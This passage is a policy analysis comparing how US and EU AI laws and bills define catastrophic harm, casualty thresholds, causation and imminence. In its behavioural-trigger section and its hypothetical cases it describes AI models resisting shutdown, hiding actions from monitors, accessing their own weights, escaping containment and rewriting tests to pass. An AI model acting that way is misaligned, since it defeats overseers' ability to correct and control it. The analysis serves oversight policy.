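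The comparison changes a lot when the casualties are injuries rather than deaths. The department values preventing an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. An incident with 51 such injuries and no deaths would just pass the FRONTIER Act's casualty test, as would one with 51 deaths, but the harm would be valued at about $73 million in the first case and about $700 million in the second. Property losses could exceed ten times that $73 million without being legally catastrophic.

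The threshold also doesn't count deaths and property damage together. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property causes about $1.45 billion of harm at the department's value for a death, but it meets neither test. A combined test could fix this, but Congress would have to write a dollar value for a death into the statute, which would be unpopular. The department's value is also meant for small risks spread across many people, so it can't show whether, as most people probably think, 50 deaths in one attack are worse than 50 deaths in separate accidents.

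### The argument over Anthropic's 50

The figure became controversial in October 2026, after Politico obtained Anthropic's draft, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model that posed an imminent risk above the threshold. Truthdig responded with the headline *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). Critics also called the proposal autocratic, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), because it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

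Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms acceptable. Neely also thinks that a test a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles, but is uneasy about companies writing it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the figures by saying that the company took them directly from California law and that they don't absolve anyone of liability. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his full statement, in which he also concedes that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

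The phrase "free kills" describes the draft unfairly. The draft's test is expected harm, so the government can go to court before anyone dies, and a company whose model caused 30 deaths could still be sued. The phrase would better fit the casualty test in the Kill Switch Act, which is met only after ten people have died, although other parts of that bill could apply sooner.

The critics are right that the draft would leave a gap, because officials couldn't seek to block a model even if they expected it to kill 30 people next week. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending the model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino says the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. Officials had to improvise with those same powers in the Fable case.

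California law offers weaker support than it seems to for making 50 casualties the threshold for stopping a model. The state's legislature chose that figure in SB 53, which Anthropic supported, but the bill uses it to define what developers must guard against. Someone can accept the figure for that purpose and still think 50 casualties is far too many to require before a model is stopped.

But Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, which critics prefer, use the same figure, so the figure can't be what makes Anthropic's draft weaker. Stanciuc reports that critics comparing the two mainly complain that Anthropic's draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence and would make it much harder for the government to block a model.

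A fixed trigger needs a number only if it depends on the amount of harm, and most of the Kill Switch Act's covered incidents don't. Even when a law does need a number, that need doesn't justify choosing 50 over 10. Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He thinks the balance of power has since changed, partly because the Hugging Face breach gave people a real case to discuss.

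Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a Chinese commentary, observes that no publicly disclosed AI incident has met the draft's conditions, so nobody has had to apply the test to a real incident. This doesn't show that the threshold is too high, since catastrophes ought to be rare.

### A low threshold for reports, a higher one for long shutdowns

The right threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day and is worth roughly that much to all its users combined. A 45-day suspension, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would cost $900 million. That is more than the $685 million value of preventing 50 deaths, so on this narrow calculation the suspension wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent those deaths.

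A three-day pause would cost $60 million, so it would be worthwhile if it had at least a 9% chance of preventing the deaths. A report that cost $100,000 to prepare would need only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of preventing them.

These numbers are crude. Revenue may overstate the cost of a suspension, because many customers could switch to another model. More importantly, 50 deaths is only the minimum, and a pathogen released with a model's help might kill thousands. With 1,000 lives at stake, the 45-day suspension would be worthwhile at a probability of about 7%. A fixed casualty figure leaves no way to weigh how likely a harm is against how large it would be, so a near-certain 40 deaths counts as less serious than a much smaller chance of 60.

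Officials can't forecast deaths precisely enough to tell an event that would kill 40 people from one that would kill 60. For a contagious pathogen, the exact threshold may hardly matter, because an outbreak that spreads could pass any of the thresholds. The choice between 10 and 50 deaths matters more for limited harms, such as an attack on one factory or one hospital.

The case for a low shutdown threshold is stronger if the first order can be mild. The Kill Switch Act requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Congressman Lieu, describes responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down fully. Ten deaths seem ample reason to slow a model down while investigators find out what happened.

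A full shutdown could kill people if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules about shutdown capabilities. It doesn't explicitly require this for emergency orders, although an order that cut power to a hospital would be hard to call proportionate.

For incident reporting, a threshold that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. California's, for example, excludes a loss of control that does no harm. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to European regulators, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts that disclosure with recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. A regulator that hears only about incidents with victims will miss most near misses, which it would need to judge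 whether the next incident could hurt more than 50 people.

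## Which kinds of harm count, and how far the AI must have caused them

In California and under the FRONTIER Act, harm that passes the threshold counts as catastrophic only if it also comes about in one of a few listed ways. If a frontier model gave hospitals the wrong dose for a common drug and 300 patients died in an afternoon, the deaths would be six times the casualty threshold. Neither text would treat them as a catastrophe, though, because nobody would have built a weapon or committed a listed crime, and the model would have stayed under its developer's control.

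### The scenarios on the American list

The California statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists three scenarios. In the first, a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model acts with no meaningful human oversight and carries out either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, a model evades the control of its developer or user. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same list, but adds cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available".

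The FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons fills a gap in California's SB 53. Suppose a ransomware gang directs a model step by step as it writes malware that shuts down a hospital network. Under SB 53 this isn't help with a listed weapon, and it probably isn't an unsupervised cyberattack, because the gang is supervising the model. SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight counts. A court could decide that criminals' oversight isn't "meaningful", but the ordinary sense of the words favours the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act the malware is arguably a cyber weapon, in which case the gang's supervision doesn't matter.

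The listed crimes require a particular state of mind. Theft requires an intent to steal, and murder usually requires an intent to kill or something close to it. A court would have to imagine a person doing what the model did and decide what that person must have had in mind. Killing through carelessness is manslaughter at most, which isn't on the list. Arson isn't on the list either, but a model that burned down a refinery by breaking into its control system would meet the cyberattack test.

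Evading control is the broadest scenario because it can lead to any kind of death or damage. An escape that harms nobody meets the definition only if it creates a risk of harm on that scale.

SB 53's list leaves out much of what California's legislators had been told about. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described malicious uses of AI, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks that come from whole industries relying on a few models. SB 53 includes the most violent malicious uses and, among malfunctions, only loss of control, but none of the systemic risks. The law firm Goodwin accurately describes the statute as focused on catastrophic risk rather than "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", but some of the missing risks could also kill many people.

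### Anthropic's lists and the EU's open definition

Anthropic's leaked draft has a shorter list. According to Stanciuc, the risk has to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If that summary is complete, the draft leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes other than cyberattacks.

Four months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had published a framework for governments. It recommended a definition in line with SB 53's but concentrated developers' duties on four categories. Three closely match the scenarios in the draft. The fourth is automated research and development "in key domains" that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Quartz describes this as AI-accelerated AI development, which is presumably the main example, but the wording would also cover automated research on viruses.

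Automated AI research doesn't injure anyone directly, so it fits oddly in a list of harms. But a model that speeds up the development of better models could leave less time to test each one. That seems a good reason to require developers to measure how much research their models can do. If a shutdown trigger has a casualty threshold, however, an official would have to connect faster research to more than 50 deaths, probably caused by a later model that doesn't exist yet.

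A Senate bill might be narrower still. Semafor reported that Senator Ted Cruz was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on legislation that Cruz described in a post on X as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The bill itself may well cover more than the post mentions.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a closed list of harms. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health and safety, the security of the public, basic rights or society more broadly. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and a risk can qualify without threatening anyone's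 life.

Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance with the Act, a company must always assess four risks, according to CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must then look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among those it should consider. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), the company also sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The EU therefore covers more kinds of harm than the American texts but gives developers more say over what level of risk is acceptable.

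| Text | Status | Weapons | Cyber | Other listed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Attacks without human oversight | Four crimes without human oversight; evading control |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | As in SB 53 |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | Biological | Cyberattacks | Escaping control |
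| Anthropic's June framework | Recommendation | Biological | Offensive cyber operations | Loss of control; automated research that amplifies the rest |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | As in SB 53 | Cyber offence | Loss of control; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the company identifies |

### What "materially contribute" requires

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. Goodwin's summary shortens this to harm that use of a model "could cause", but the law can treat contributing to a harm differently from causing it. Because the wording includes "storage", a developer that never released its model might still count as contributing if thieves copied the weights from a badly protected server and used them in an attack.

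A court might have to answer this question after a disaster, for example if California's attorney general sued a company for failing to report one. The court would have to find that the model did something on the list and that harm above the threshold arose from that incident. It would also have to find that the risk had been foreseeable and material, that the developer's work with the model materially contributed to the harm, and that no exclusion applied. Neither text defines "materially contribute".

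The law usually starts with "but-for" cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Federal law gave the dealer a longer sentence if death "results from" the drug, and the Supreme Court held that those words require but-for cause. The experts couldn't say that the man would have lived without the heroin, so the Court overturned the longer sentence. It noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead.

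The FRONTIER Act uses the word "contribute", so the government could argue that but-for cause isn't required. British courts have used nearly the same wording since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a foundry worker became ill from breathing silica dust. The dust came from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed materially to the illness, and it treated any contribution that wasn't negligible as material. American courts don't have to follow that case, but if they did, a model could be a material contributor even where the attackers might have succeeded without it.

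A looser test would require only that the model increased the risk. The choice between this and but-for cause can decide a case. Say that a group planning a chemical attack has a 6% chance of success by itself and a 10% chance with a model's help. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is:

(10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40%

This assumes that the model's help never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. A civil court deciding what was more likely than not would find that the model wasn't a but-for cause, although it raised the chance of success by two thirds. If the group's own chance had been 4%, the figure would be 60% and the court would find that the model was a but-for cause. On this kind of evidence, a model passes the but-for test only if it more than doubles the risk. In both examples, the model would pass an increased-risk test.

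The calculation changes when an official has to decide before the attack. In the 6% example, the model raises the chance of a successful attack from 6% to 10%, so the risk under the but-for test is the four-point increase. If contribution is enough, the official can count all 10%, because the model would have helped in every successful attempt. Two officials who agree on the facts could therefore report risks that differ by a factor of two and a half.

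The but-for test also fails when several models offer the same help. Each developer could truthfully argue that the attackers would have used a competitor's model instead, so no model would be a but-for cause of the harm. "Materially contribute" avoids this problem, which is probably the best reason to prefer it. But the phrase has no clear lower limit. If a plotter used a model to translate one article and format a shopping list, neither text would give a court a basis for calling that help immaterial.

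### Public information and other software

Both texts exclude risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the exemptions that legislators added to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Some such exclusion is reasonable, because without one a developer might have to prevent its model from repeating material from a chemistry textbook.

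The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from excusing its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that another company's chatbot already gives them.

The FRONTIER Act may undo this protection. Its weapons scenario covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and that phrase has no exception for foundation models. A developer could argue that the scenario doesn't apply because anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model that gives the same help. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a court might treat the difference in wording as deliberate. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by only a few months, developers could soon make this argument about many kinds of assistance. California's "expert-level" wording doesn't have this problem.

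Both texts also exclude lawful federal activity, and harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Although models usually act through programs that other companies wrote, the software exclusion adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution. If a model correctly reports that a chemical tank is full and a separate faulty program keeps pumping, the exclusion protects the developer, but the definition very likely would have done so anyway. If a model and another company's hacking tool both contribute materially to an attack, the exclusion doesn't protect the developer.

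### Four cases

The table applies the texts to four invented cases. In California and the EU, covering a case mainly means that the developer should have assessed the risk, while the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Kill Switch Act would also let the government try to stop the model.

| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
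| Weapon plot aided by reassembled public papers | Probably | Probably | If the weapon is biological | Not before an attack | Yes |
| Autonomous fraud costing $1.2 billion | Yes, if a single incident | Yes, if a single incident | Probably not | Yes | Possibly |
| Grid failure from an ordinary error | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation with no deaths | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

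Suppose three people with no laboratory training want to release a pathogen in an airport. They use an AI model to read 200 published papers, pick out the steps that work, fill in what each paper leaves out and explain why their first attempts failed. All the facts in the model's answers have already been published in journals.

The developer would rely on the public-information exclusion. The government could reply that no public source contains the assembled protocol, so nothing "substantially similar" is accessible. It could also argue that the exclusion covers only information, and that explaining a failed experiment to someone is assistance. The government's arguments seem stronger, though they would be weaker if a single review article already contained most of the protocol.

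A court has previously taken seriously the danger of combining public information. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government argued that part of the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The case is only a rough guide because it arose under a different law, which had no exclusion like this one.

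Causation could be harder to prove than the exclusion. The committee's analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots gave them detailed protocols and named DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the chatbots added. Evaluators would need that comparison to estimate the two percentages in the chemical-attack example. If one of the three plotters were a trained virologist, the model might have saved them only a few weeks, and that contribution may not be material.

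In a hypothetical fraud, someone gives a model access to a set of email accounts and tells it to make as much money as possible. Over one weekend, it impersonates a bank's executives and persuades staff to send $1.2 billion to accounts abroad. The case fits both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act if the weekend counts as a single incident. The loss exceeds $1 billion, both texts count intangible property, nobody supervised the model, and a person who did the same would have committed theft by false pretence.

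If the criminal instead stays at the keyboard and approves each transfer, there is meaningful human involvement, so the same theft probably falls outside both texts unless the model also hacked into something. The drafters presumably wanted to leave crimes that people commit with AI to the criminal law. That makes sense for punishing the thief, but it doesn't stop the model from helping other thieves.

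The Kill Switch Act avoids the problem because it has no list of crimes. The U.S. House text covers any conduct that is "unintended by a developer or operator" and does enough economic damage, and $1.2 billion is far above its threshold. The thief intended the fraud but the developer didn't, and the word "or" suggests that the developer's lack of intent is enough. Anthropic's draft probably wouldn't cover the fraud, because deceiving bank staff by email isn't obviously a cyberattack.

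**The grid failure.** An electricity company uses a model to balance supply and demand. One January night the model misreads the units in a maintenance file and disconnects several power stations. The blackout lasts three days and 70 people die, mostly from cold or because medical equipment stops working. Nobody attacked the grid, and the model was performing the task the company had given it.

This case shows the largest gap in the American list. The model didn't evade anyone's control, and an engineer who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder. SB 53's opening findings warn that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but its definition leaves out most malfunctions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model's developer might still have to report the blackout as a loss of control, since the bill doesn't define that phrase. But the Secretary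 of Commerce would have no emergency power unless another risk met the definition.

The Kill Switch Act covers the blackout because the model's unintended conduct killed more than ten people. Its word "causes" is stronger than "materially contribute", and after *Burrage* a court would probably require but-for cause. That could be hard to prove, because large blackouts often have several causes. In 2003, overgrown trees and a bug in an alarm system both helped turn a local fault into a blackout for about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. But an event can have more than one but-for cause, so the electricity company's failure to check the model's work wouldn't automatically rule out an order.

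In the EU, the model's developer should have considered accidents and threats to critical sectors in advance. It must also report within two days if its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company might argue that a blackout was reversible because it ended after three days, even though 70 people died.

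Product safety law and electricity regulation already deal with faulty equipment, so there is a fairly convincing case for leaving ordinary errors to them when one company has one bad installation. The case is much weaker if 40 electricity companies use the same model, because the same mistake could occur at all of them in the same week. The Assembly committee's analysis makes this point about healthcare and finance, where a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures across the sector.

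Suppose a political consultant uses an AI model to run a million fake accounts, analyse each voter and tailor messages to them. The campaign convinces a large number of people that their polling places have moved, and many of them don't vote, but nobody is hurt and no property is lost.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't cover this campaign, both because the harm isn't death, injury or property damage and because manipulation isn't a listed scenario. If the campaign had started a riot that killed 60 people, it would have met the casualty threshold but still wouldn't have matched a listed scenario. The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't apply either, unless the model had hidden its actions from a monitoring system or pursued a goal of its own.

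Under the EU Code, harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that developers must always assess. At least one American company, Anthropic, already includes it in its own compliance framework, according to its *Voluntary commitments* page, but neither the company's June proposals nor the reported draft includes it. There is reasonably good evidence that models can manipulate people. The committee cites research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, especially when they have personal information about the person they are talking to. It's much harder to show that a particular campaign changed an election.

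### Closed lists and open ones

The best argument for a closed list is that it restrains officials. A company that faces heavy fines for disobeying a shutdown order should be able to know in advance what would justify one. It can test a model for help with pathogens, but not for every "negative effect on society". There is also a realistic risk that officials will use a vague standard to act on a grudge. Quartz reports that the US government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Manipulation would be an especially dangerous ground for a shutdown, because political campaigns routinely accuse each other of it and an order based on what a model tells voters would raise free-speech problems.

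A closed list forces legislators to guess which disasters will happen. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors added cyber weapons only ten months after SB 53 became law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to review the list of scenarios. The FRONTIER Act gives officials no power to add a scenario. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that the set of risks in its framework "may need to be adjusted over time".

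A catch-all phrase at the end of the list would have limited effect, because American courts usually read a general phrase that follows a list of specific things as covering only similar things. SB 1047 had a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity". A judge could still decide that a misread maintenance file has too little in common with nerve gas and cyberattacks to be covered, no matter how many people died.

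The EU names four risks and requires a search for others. This open definition seems sensible for planning, but for shutdowns legislators would do better to keep the list closed and add the scenarios they can already see are missing.

The most obvious harm to add is the failure of a critical service that relies on the model. The Kill Switch Act's possible safeguards include moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology. In the grid case, ordering this first would be much safer than ordering a shutdown, particularly if other electricity companies were using the model that night.

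## How likely and how close the harm must be

How likely a harm is and how soon it could happen are separate questions, since a harm can be almost certain but two years away, or very unlikely but possible tomorrow. Most of the laws and bills use only a word or two to cover both.

These laws and proposals use four tests for how likely and how close the harm must be. California's SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material" risk. Anthropic's leaked draft requires a "foreseeable, imminent" one, and Representative Jacobs used similar words, "serious and immediate danger", for the planned SAFE AI Act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. But some of the incidents the bill defines involve only dangerous behaviour by a model, with no harm to anyone, which amounts to a fourth test. The FRONTIER Act requires an "imminent catastrophic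 risk", and lawyers could read its definition of that phrase as either California's test or Anthropic's.

### Foreseeable and material risks

In accident law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if it was unlikely. Frontier companies already plan for the listed harms, so the word "foreseeable" probably excludes little except kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

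"Material" therefore matters more, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on both the probability of the merger and its size. If courts treated AI risks the same way, a tiny chance of a million deaths could be material, while the same chance of 51 injuries might not be. A developer would reply that "material" just means substantial, and that a 1-in-1,000 chance isn't substantial however many people it might kill.

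None of the texts gives a minimum probability, though other regulators do. Under American aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure should be "extremely improbable", which means roughly one in a billion for each hour of flight. Aircraft engineers can support that figure with data on how often parts fail. AI developers have no comparable data, so any number in a statute would probably be more precise than the evidence justifies.

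### "Present or impending"

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge property damage. The words "present or impending" therefore describe the risk, not the harm. A model that might help someone start an epidemic in two years poses a present risk, even though the epidemic is not near.

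On this broad reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing. It would exclude risks that the developer had already removed and risks that could come only from a model in the distant future. It might even widen the Secretary of Commerce's power, because an "impending" risk is one that doesn't exist yet. The Secretary could then suspend a training run on the grounds that the model was about to become dangerous.

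American courts have accepted something similar in environmental law. A federal waste statute lets people sue over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat has to exist now, but people might not feel its effects until later. A leaking dump can qualify even if nobody will fall ill for years.

Several other parts of the bill support the narrower reading, that the harm itself must be close. A licensed evaluator has to refer a model to the Secretary if the model fails the bill's standard for reducing risk "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words would add almost nothing if every failure counted. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the imminence of the risk rules that out. This exception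 makes sense only if imminence has something to do with time. The Secretary must lift an order when the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this as the point when "the risk has passed", which sounds much more like the end of an emergency than of a long-term danger.

Courts also try to avoid readings that leave a word with no effect, so they seem somewhat more likely to adopt the narrower reading. But the broader reading is closer to the literal definition, and a Secretary who wanted to act early could adopt it in good faith. It would probably stand for at least the first few weeks, since the bill largely prevents courts from intervening in provisional orders.

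The choice also affects other agencies, because the emergency section is the exclusive federal route only for an *imminent* catastrophic risk. If "imminent" is read broadly enough to cover nearly every catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department gains power and other agencies lose nearly all their power to restrict a model on such grounds. Under the narrower reading, those agencies could still use export controls or other existing powers against a more distant danger.

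All of this concerns the July text, which Trahan has since revised.

### How Anthropic's draft uses imminence

Imminence mattered much less in the framework that Anthropic published in June. Under one of its options, an agency could act if a risk assessment or outside evaluation found that a deployed model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. Imminence affected only how quickly the agency could respond. If the agency had to go to court, an imminent risk could justify temporary measures or a faster lawsuit.

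By October, the draft bill allowed a model to be blocked only if the harm was imminent. A company spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is hard to accept on this point, because a significant risk that isn't yet imminent could justify action under the framework but not under the draft. Still, the draft doesn't flatly contradict the framework, which presented its approaches as a menu and suggested that governments might start with a lighter one. Anthropic plans to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc.

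The draft also lets evaluators delay reporting an imminent risk. They have 72 hours to report it, but Tech Times UK points out that the period starts when they complete their assessment. An evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could legally wait more than five weeks. The FRONTIER Act instead starts the 72 hours when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, and requires an earlier report if practicable.

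The statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs uses the word "immediate", which is if anything stricter than "imminent". But Jacobs was describing an outline in a press statement, and the statute may require something different.

### Dangerous behaviour without casualties

Three of the four kinds of "covered incident" in the Kill Switch Act need no deaths or damage. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, these are interfering with a shutdown, hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples of such a scenario:

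- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context"
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants the government to have clear authority to shut down "rogue AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A model's behaviour is a sensible basis for that authority because nobody has to forecast a death toll. If a model blocks a shutdown command in routine use, that is important evidence of what might happen in an emergency.

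The wording covers much more than rogue models, though. If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent rewrites the tests, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, because the programmer wanted working software. If a hotel asks an assistant to clear old bookings and it deletes next month's, the developer could argue that the assistant had the right goal but carried it out badly. That distinction is fair when the model picks the wrong file, but it's harder to maintain when the model has misunderstood what the person wants, because it is then pursuing something the person didn't intend.

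Such mistakes are common enough to matter. If a model handles 100 million tasks a day and pursues an unintended goal in one of every 100,000, it produces:

100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 covered incidents a day

The company would have to report every one of them within 15 days, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would always have grounds for an order. The only real limit would be that the order must be proportionate. A court might use the four examples to confine the definition to serious cases, but the drafters introduced them with "including", which usually means a list isn't complete.

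The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules handle this better. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Similar wording in the Kill Switch Act would exclude the hotel bookings but still cover a model that switched off its own monitor before working on a power grid.

*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends defining "loss of control", the FRONTIER Act's other behavioural category, to clearly include escape from a test environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, also wants to add containment language to the bill in response to the Hugging Face breach, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

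Behavioural triggers also depend on someone noticing the behaviour. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that today's misbehaving models are fairly easy to catch, but that developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so training selects for misbehaviour that goes undetected. If a company reported fewer escapes each year, an official couldn't tell from the reports whether its models had stopped trying to escape or were trying only when nobody was watching.

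A small amendment could let officials use the Kill Switch Act earlier. The bill requires the Secretary, when writing rules on shutdown capabilities, to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down or disabling one of its capabilities, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. If the amendment allowed emergency orders to impose these measures on the same evidence, the orders would cover some of the dangers that testers find before anything goes wrong.

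### A small chance of a million deaths

Suppose evaluators are worried about two models. The "pathogen model" has a 1-in-1,000 chance over the next year of helping someone start an outbreak that kills a million people. The "escaped model" has got into the control system of a chemical plant, and engineers think there is an even chance that it will cause a leak this week that kills 60. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

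Pathogen model: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Escaped model: 1/2 × 60 = 30

An imminence test catches only the escaped model, although the pathogen model's expected toll is 33 times as high.

The time period accounts for part of this difference. If the pathogen model's risk is spread evenly over the year, its expected toll this week is about 19 deaths, so the escaped model is more urgent. After 11 days, however, the pathogen model's expected toll exceeds the escaped model's, and over the 45 days of a provisional FRONTIER Act order it reaches about 123. Suspending the pathogen model for that long would prevent more expected deaths than stopping the escaped model, unless the would-be attackers waited until the suspension ended.

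The figure of 1 in 1,000 is much less reliable than the engineers' estimate, because the engineers can inspect the valves, whereas nobody has a track record of forecasting AI-assisted epidemics. If the evaluators overestimated the risk by a factor of 33, the two expected tolls would be equal, and an error of that size is quite possible for an event that has never happened.

The table adds a third model, which blocked a shutdown command in a warehouse without hurting anyone.

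| Text | Status | Pathogen model | Escaped model | Blocked shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law; no shutdown power | Probably | Yes | Only if it shows a catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | No | Yes | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act, as Jacobs described it | Planned bill | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, broad reading | Bill | Probably | Yes | Only if it shows a catastrophic risk |
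| FRONTIER Act, narrow reading | Bill | No | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | No | Yes, because it has already escaped | Yes |

### Why a law might require imminence

Officials make fewer mistakes about harms that are close, because there is usually more evidence. Suppose they screen 200 models, two of which would cause a catastrophe if left alone. Their test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, so if officials shut down every flagged model, about 85% of the shutdowns would be mistakes. Waiting for firmer evidence, such as an identified attacker or a model moving through a network, would prevent most of these mistakes.

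Orders against distant risks also have no natural end. If a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk justifies suspending the pathogen model in March, the same risk probably justifies renewing the order in June and September. The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on renewals, so an emergency power without an imminence test could become a permanent ban, or a licensing system with no rules for getting a licence. Licensing advanced models may be a good idea, but Congress should debate it openly.

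The other worry is that officials could abuse the power. An official can describe a frightening scenario for almost any capable model, and a company can't prove that the chance of it is below 1 in 1,000. The Fable export controls, which relied on powers that the Institute for Law & AI calls "potentially legally questionable", are a reason to want a strict test. They also suggest that if the test is too strict, officials may turn to another power with fewer protections.

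Lawmakers could limit abuse without making officials wait until harm is imminent. Anthropic's June framework suggested that an agency should act only on specific violations, including a finding of significant risk by an evaluator or the developer, and not on its own assessment. It also suggested that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards. Either measure would make it harder to punish a company over a grudge.

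### Harms that are too close to stop

An imminence test can delay action on weapons risks until it is too late to help. Suppose a group gets a working protocol from the pathogen model in January, buys equipment in April, grows the pathogen in August and releases it in September. Suspending the model before it provided the protocol could stop the attack. By August the attack is clearly imminent, but the group no longer needs the model. The police might still stop them, but ordering the developer to suspend the model would not help.

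Open-weight models create the same problem, because an order is useful only before the weights are published, when the harm may still be months away. If a model is itself carrying out a cyberattack, however, stopping the model can stop the attack even at a late stage.

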